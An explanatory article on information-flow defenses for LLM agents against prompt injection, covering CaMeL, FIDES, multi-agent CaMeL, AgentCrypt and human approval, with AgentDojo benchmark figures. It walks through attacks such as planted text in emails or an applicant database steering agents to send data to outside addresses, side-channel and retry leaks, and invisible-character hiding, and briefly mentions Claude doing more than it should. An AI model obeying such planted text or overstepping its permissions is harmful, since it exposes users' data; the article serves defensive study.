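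Untrusted data sometimes needs an exception too, called endorsement, which lets the agent treat it as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts an incoming email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. If the category has to come from a short fixed list, an attacker can affect which category the agent picks but can't write the subject line.

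### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder and says that Bob's address is in the latest email.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, finds Bob's address and sends the reminder.
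2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address where the privileged model can't see it, and records that it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

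Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split alone would not protect this user, because text in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's labels and rules deal with that weakness. The researchers call the labels "capabilities", but they are tags on data and work differently from Hardy's capabilities.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a step to the program. The text can still change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Somebody has to write rules for each tool, and whether a changed value can do harm depends on those rules.

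Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings for office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It also has about 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in an early test.

Garby and colleagues later ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with the data rules off and 37.5% with them on. Across GPT-5.2 and a second model, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the rules and in none of 588 with them.

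On these tasks, separating the two models evidently provided most of the protection, and the rules caused much of the loss in usefulness. But the rules are meant to stop attacks that change a value within a planned step, such as Bob's address, so a benchmark with few such attacks would understate their benefit.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, Randori, which always enforces its rules but lets the planning model write endorsements into the program before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs. Removing the endorsements reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results fit the argument that useful work needs exceptions.

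### FIDES, step by step

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program in advance. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan one step at a time. Suppose a user asks the agent to check their three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to their calendar.

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted parts and shows the planning model only names that stand for them.
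2. The planning model has a quarantined model check for a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants. FIDES stores these under another name.
4. The planning model passes that name to the calendar tool, and FIDES fills in the details without showing them to the planning model.

FIDES hides data from the planning model only if the data is less trusted or more confidential than what the model has already read, rather than hiding every result. The model can therefore use trusted results normally.

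FIDES can apply two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to recipients allowed to read it. In the example, the yes-or-no answer comes from untrusted emails, so using it requires an exception. Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the answer carries at most one bit. However, a task with many such questions lets more through.

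The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. The basic agent puts everything it reads into one conversation. The last row is the simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
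| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The rules hurt the basic agent because they can block most of its possible next actions after a single untrusted result. FIDES recovers some of the loss, except in travel, where the rules permit many actions anyway and GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden data. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

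Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent without rules and none on any agent with rules. They had labeled every type of field that AgentDojo's attackers use as untrusted, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can also label data as belonging to a particular user, and the software checks its rules before a sensitive tool runs.

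### Leaks that remain

FIDES prevents an agent from copying a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but it doesn't stop the agent's choices from revealing information about the secret. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain figure, the supplier learns something about the balance even though the email doesn't mention it. Full noninterference would prevent this leak, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would in practice forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret. The FIDES guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of actions or the size of network messages.

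CaMeL tries to track choices of this kind, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss one when a secret causes the program to skip a step. They also found that CaMeL can leak secrets when it retries after a failure. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the label tracking doesn't cover retries.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its programs satisfy a form of noninterference. The theorem still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, and endorsements weaken the protection against untrusted data. Tallam and Miller list other signals that can reveal a secret in CaMeL, such as errors, running time and how many times a step repeats.

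Willison quotes the CaMeL paper, which says prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved". The paper also notes that users have to write and maintain the rules, and may tire of requests for approval.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, the employee pasted in the malicious prompt, so CaMeL's privileged model would probably have included the theft in its program. A rule against sending credentials to outside addresses could still have stopped the theft.

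### Several agents and other successors

Many systems now divide a task among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested a system with three agents that each ran CaMeL (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A coordinator asked the first agent for data about job applicants, then told the second to send a summary to a colleague on Slack.

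The researchers had planted text in the applicant database. The coordinator's program treated the data as untrusted but included the summary in its message to the second agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions, if a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, at least one possible user request would let that data influence an agent's plan.

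Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

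GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so these attacks are probably too weak to test the strongest models. The researchers also left the data rules off, so the results support the guarantee about which actions the agents take but don't test protection for the data in those actions.

CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

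Most failures occurred because the program couldn't handle a situation it wasn't written for. For instance, an agent might find no data for the requested dates and return data for nearby dates instead, and the program would continue without detecting the substitution. The SQL agent that never reads its results has the same weakness. Stronger models write better programs, so these failures will probably keep becoming less common, but no model can account for everything in a database it hasn't seen.

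*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It also guarantees that only planned actions can run, but the data in those actions may still be unsafe. *CaMeLoT* (2026) aims to verify a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call.

### Keeping the data encrypted

Another approach is to encrypt the data so that the agents handling it can't read it. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) at J.P. Morgan built *AgentCrypt*, which does this. When an agent looks something up, a tool encrypts the result before the agent receives it, so that only the people entitled to see it can decrypt it. If the agent confuses an employee called Aron with one called Aaron and fetches the wrong salary, the manager who asked can't decrypt it, and neither can any agent that passes it along.

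When a task requires a calculation, fully homomorphic encryption lets software add up encrypted salaries, for example, and produce an encrypted total without decrypting any of them. This takes extra computing, and AgentCrypt makes it optional. In its standard version, an agent calculates with readable data, and separate software encrypts the result.

An encrypted result can still leak a secret if the wrong person can decrypt it. In an example from AgentCrypt, Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to read either salary, but which one she receives reveals whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. AgentCrypt prevents this by encrypting the result so that only someone allowed to see all three salaries can read it.

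The same rule would hide a department's average salary from anyone who isn't allowed to see every salary in it. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore let a company approve certain calculations and decide who may read the results. This is declassification, which carries the same risks whether or not the software encrypted the inputs.

In tests, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 scenarios, and the system protected the data in all of them, even when the agents made mistakes. This is an advantage over defenses that rely on the model's judgment. But the guarantee covers only who can decrypt a result, not what an authorized reader can deduce from several results. It also applies only to data that somebody has tagged with the right access policy.

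### Asking a person to approve

When rules can't determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask a person. Claude Code originally asked users before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests.

Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The more worrying finding is that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experts are vulnerable when tired. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

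One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it can work freely on files in the user's project but can't use the network by default. This cut approval requests by 84%. The company also added an automatic mode in which software approves safer actions. It catches about 83% of the cases where Claude does more than it should.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention, though an interruption can come after the agent has sent the data.

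Tallam and Miller suggest matching the level of approval to the possible harm. An agent could read public data without asking, request a quick confirmation before moving a user's file, and need stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. People would have fewer decisions to review, but they would still need to see what matters in each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide data in an email using invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve it.

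Approval is particularly weak against inference because each query in a tracker attack looks like an ordinary request for statistics. To recognize the attack, a reviewer who sees the queries one at a time would have to remember the earlier ones and notice that two of them cover groups that differ by only one person.
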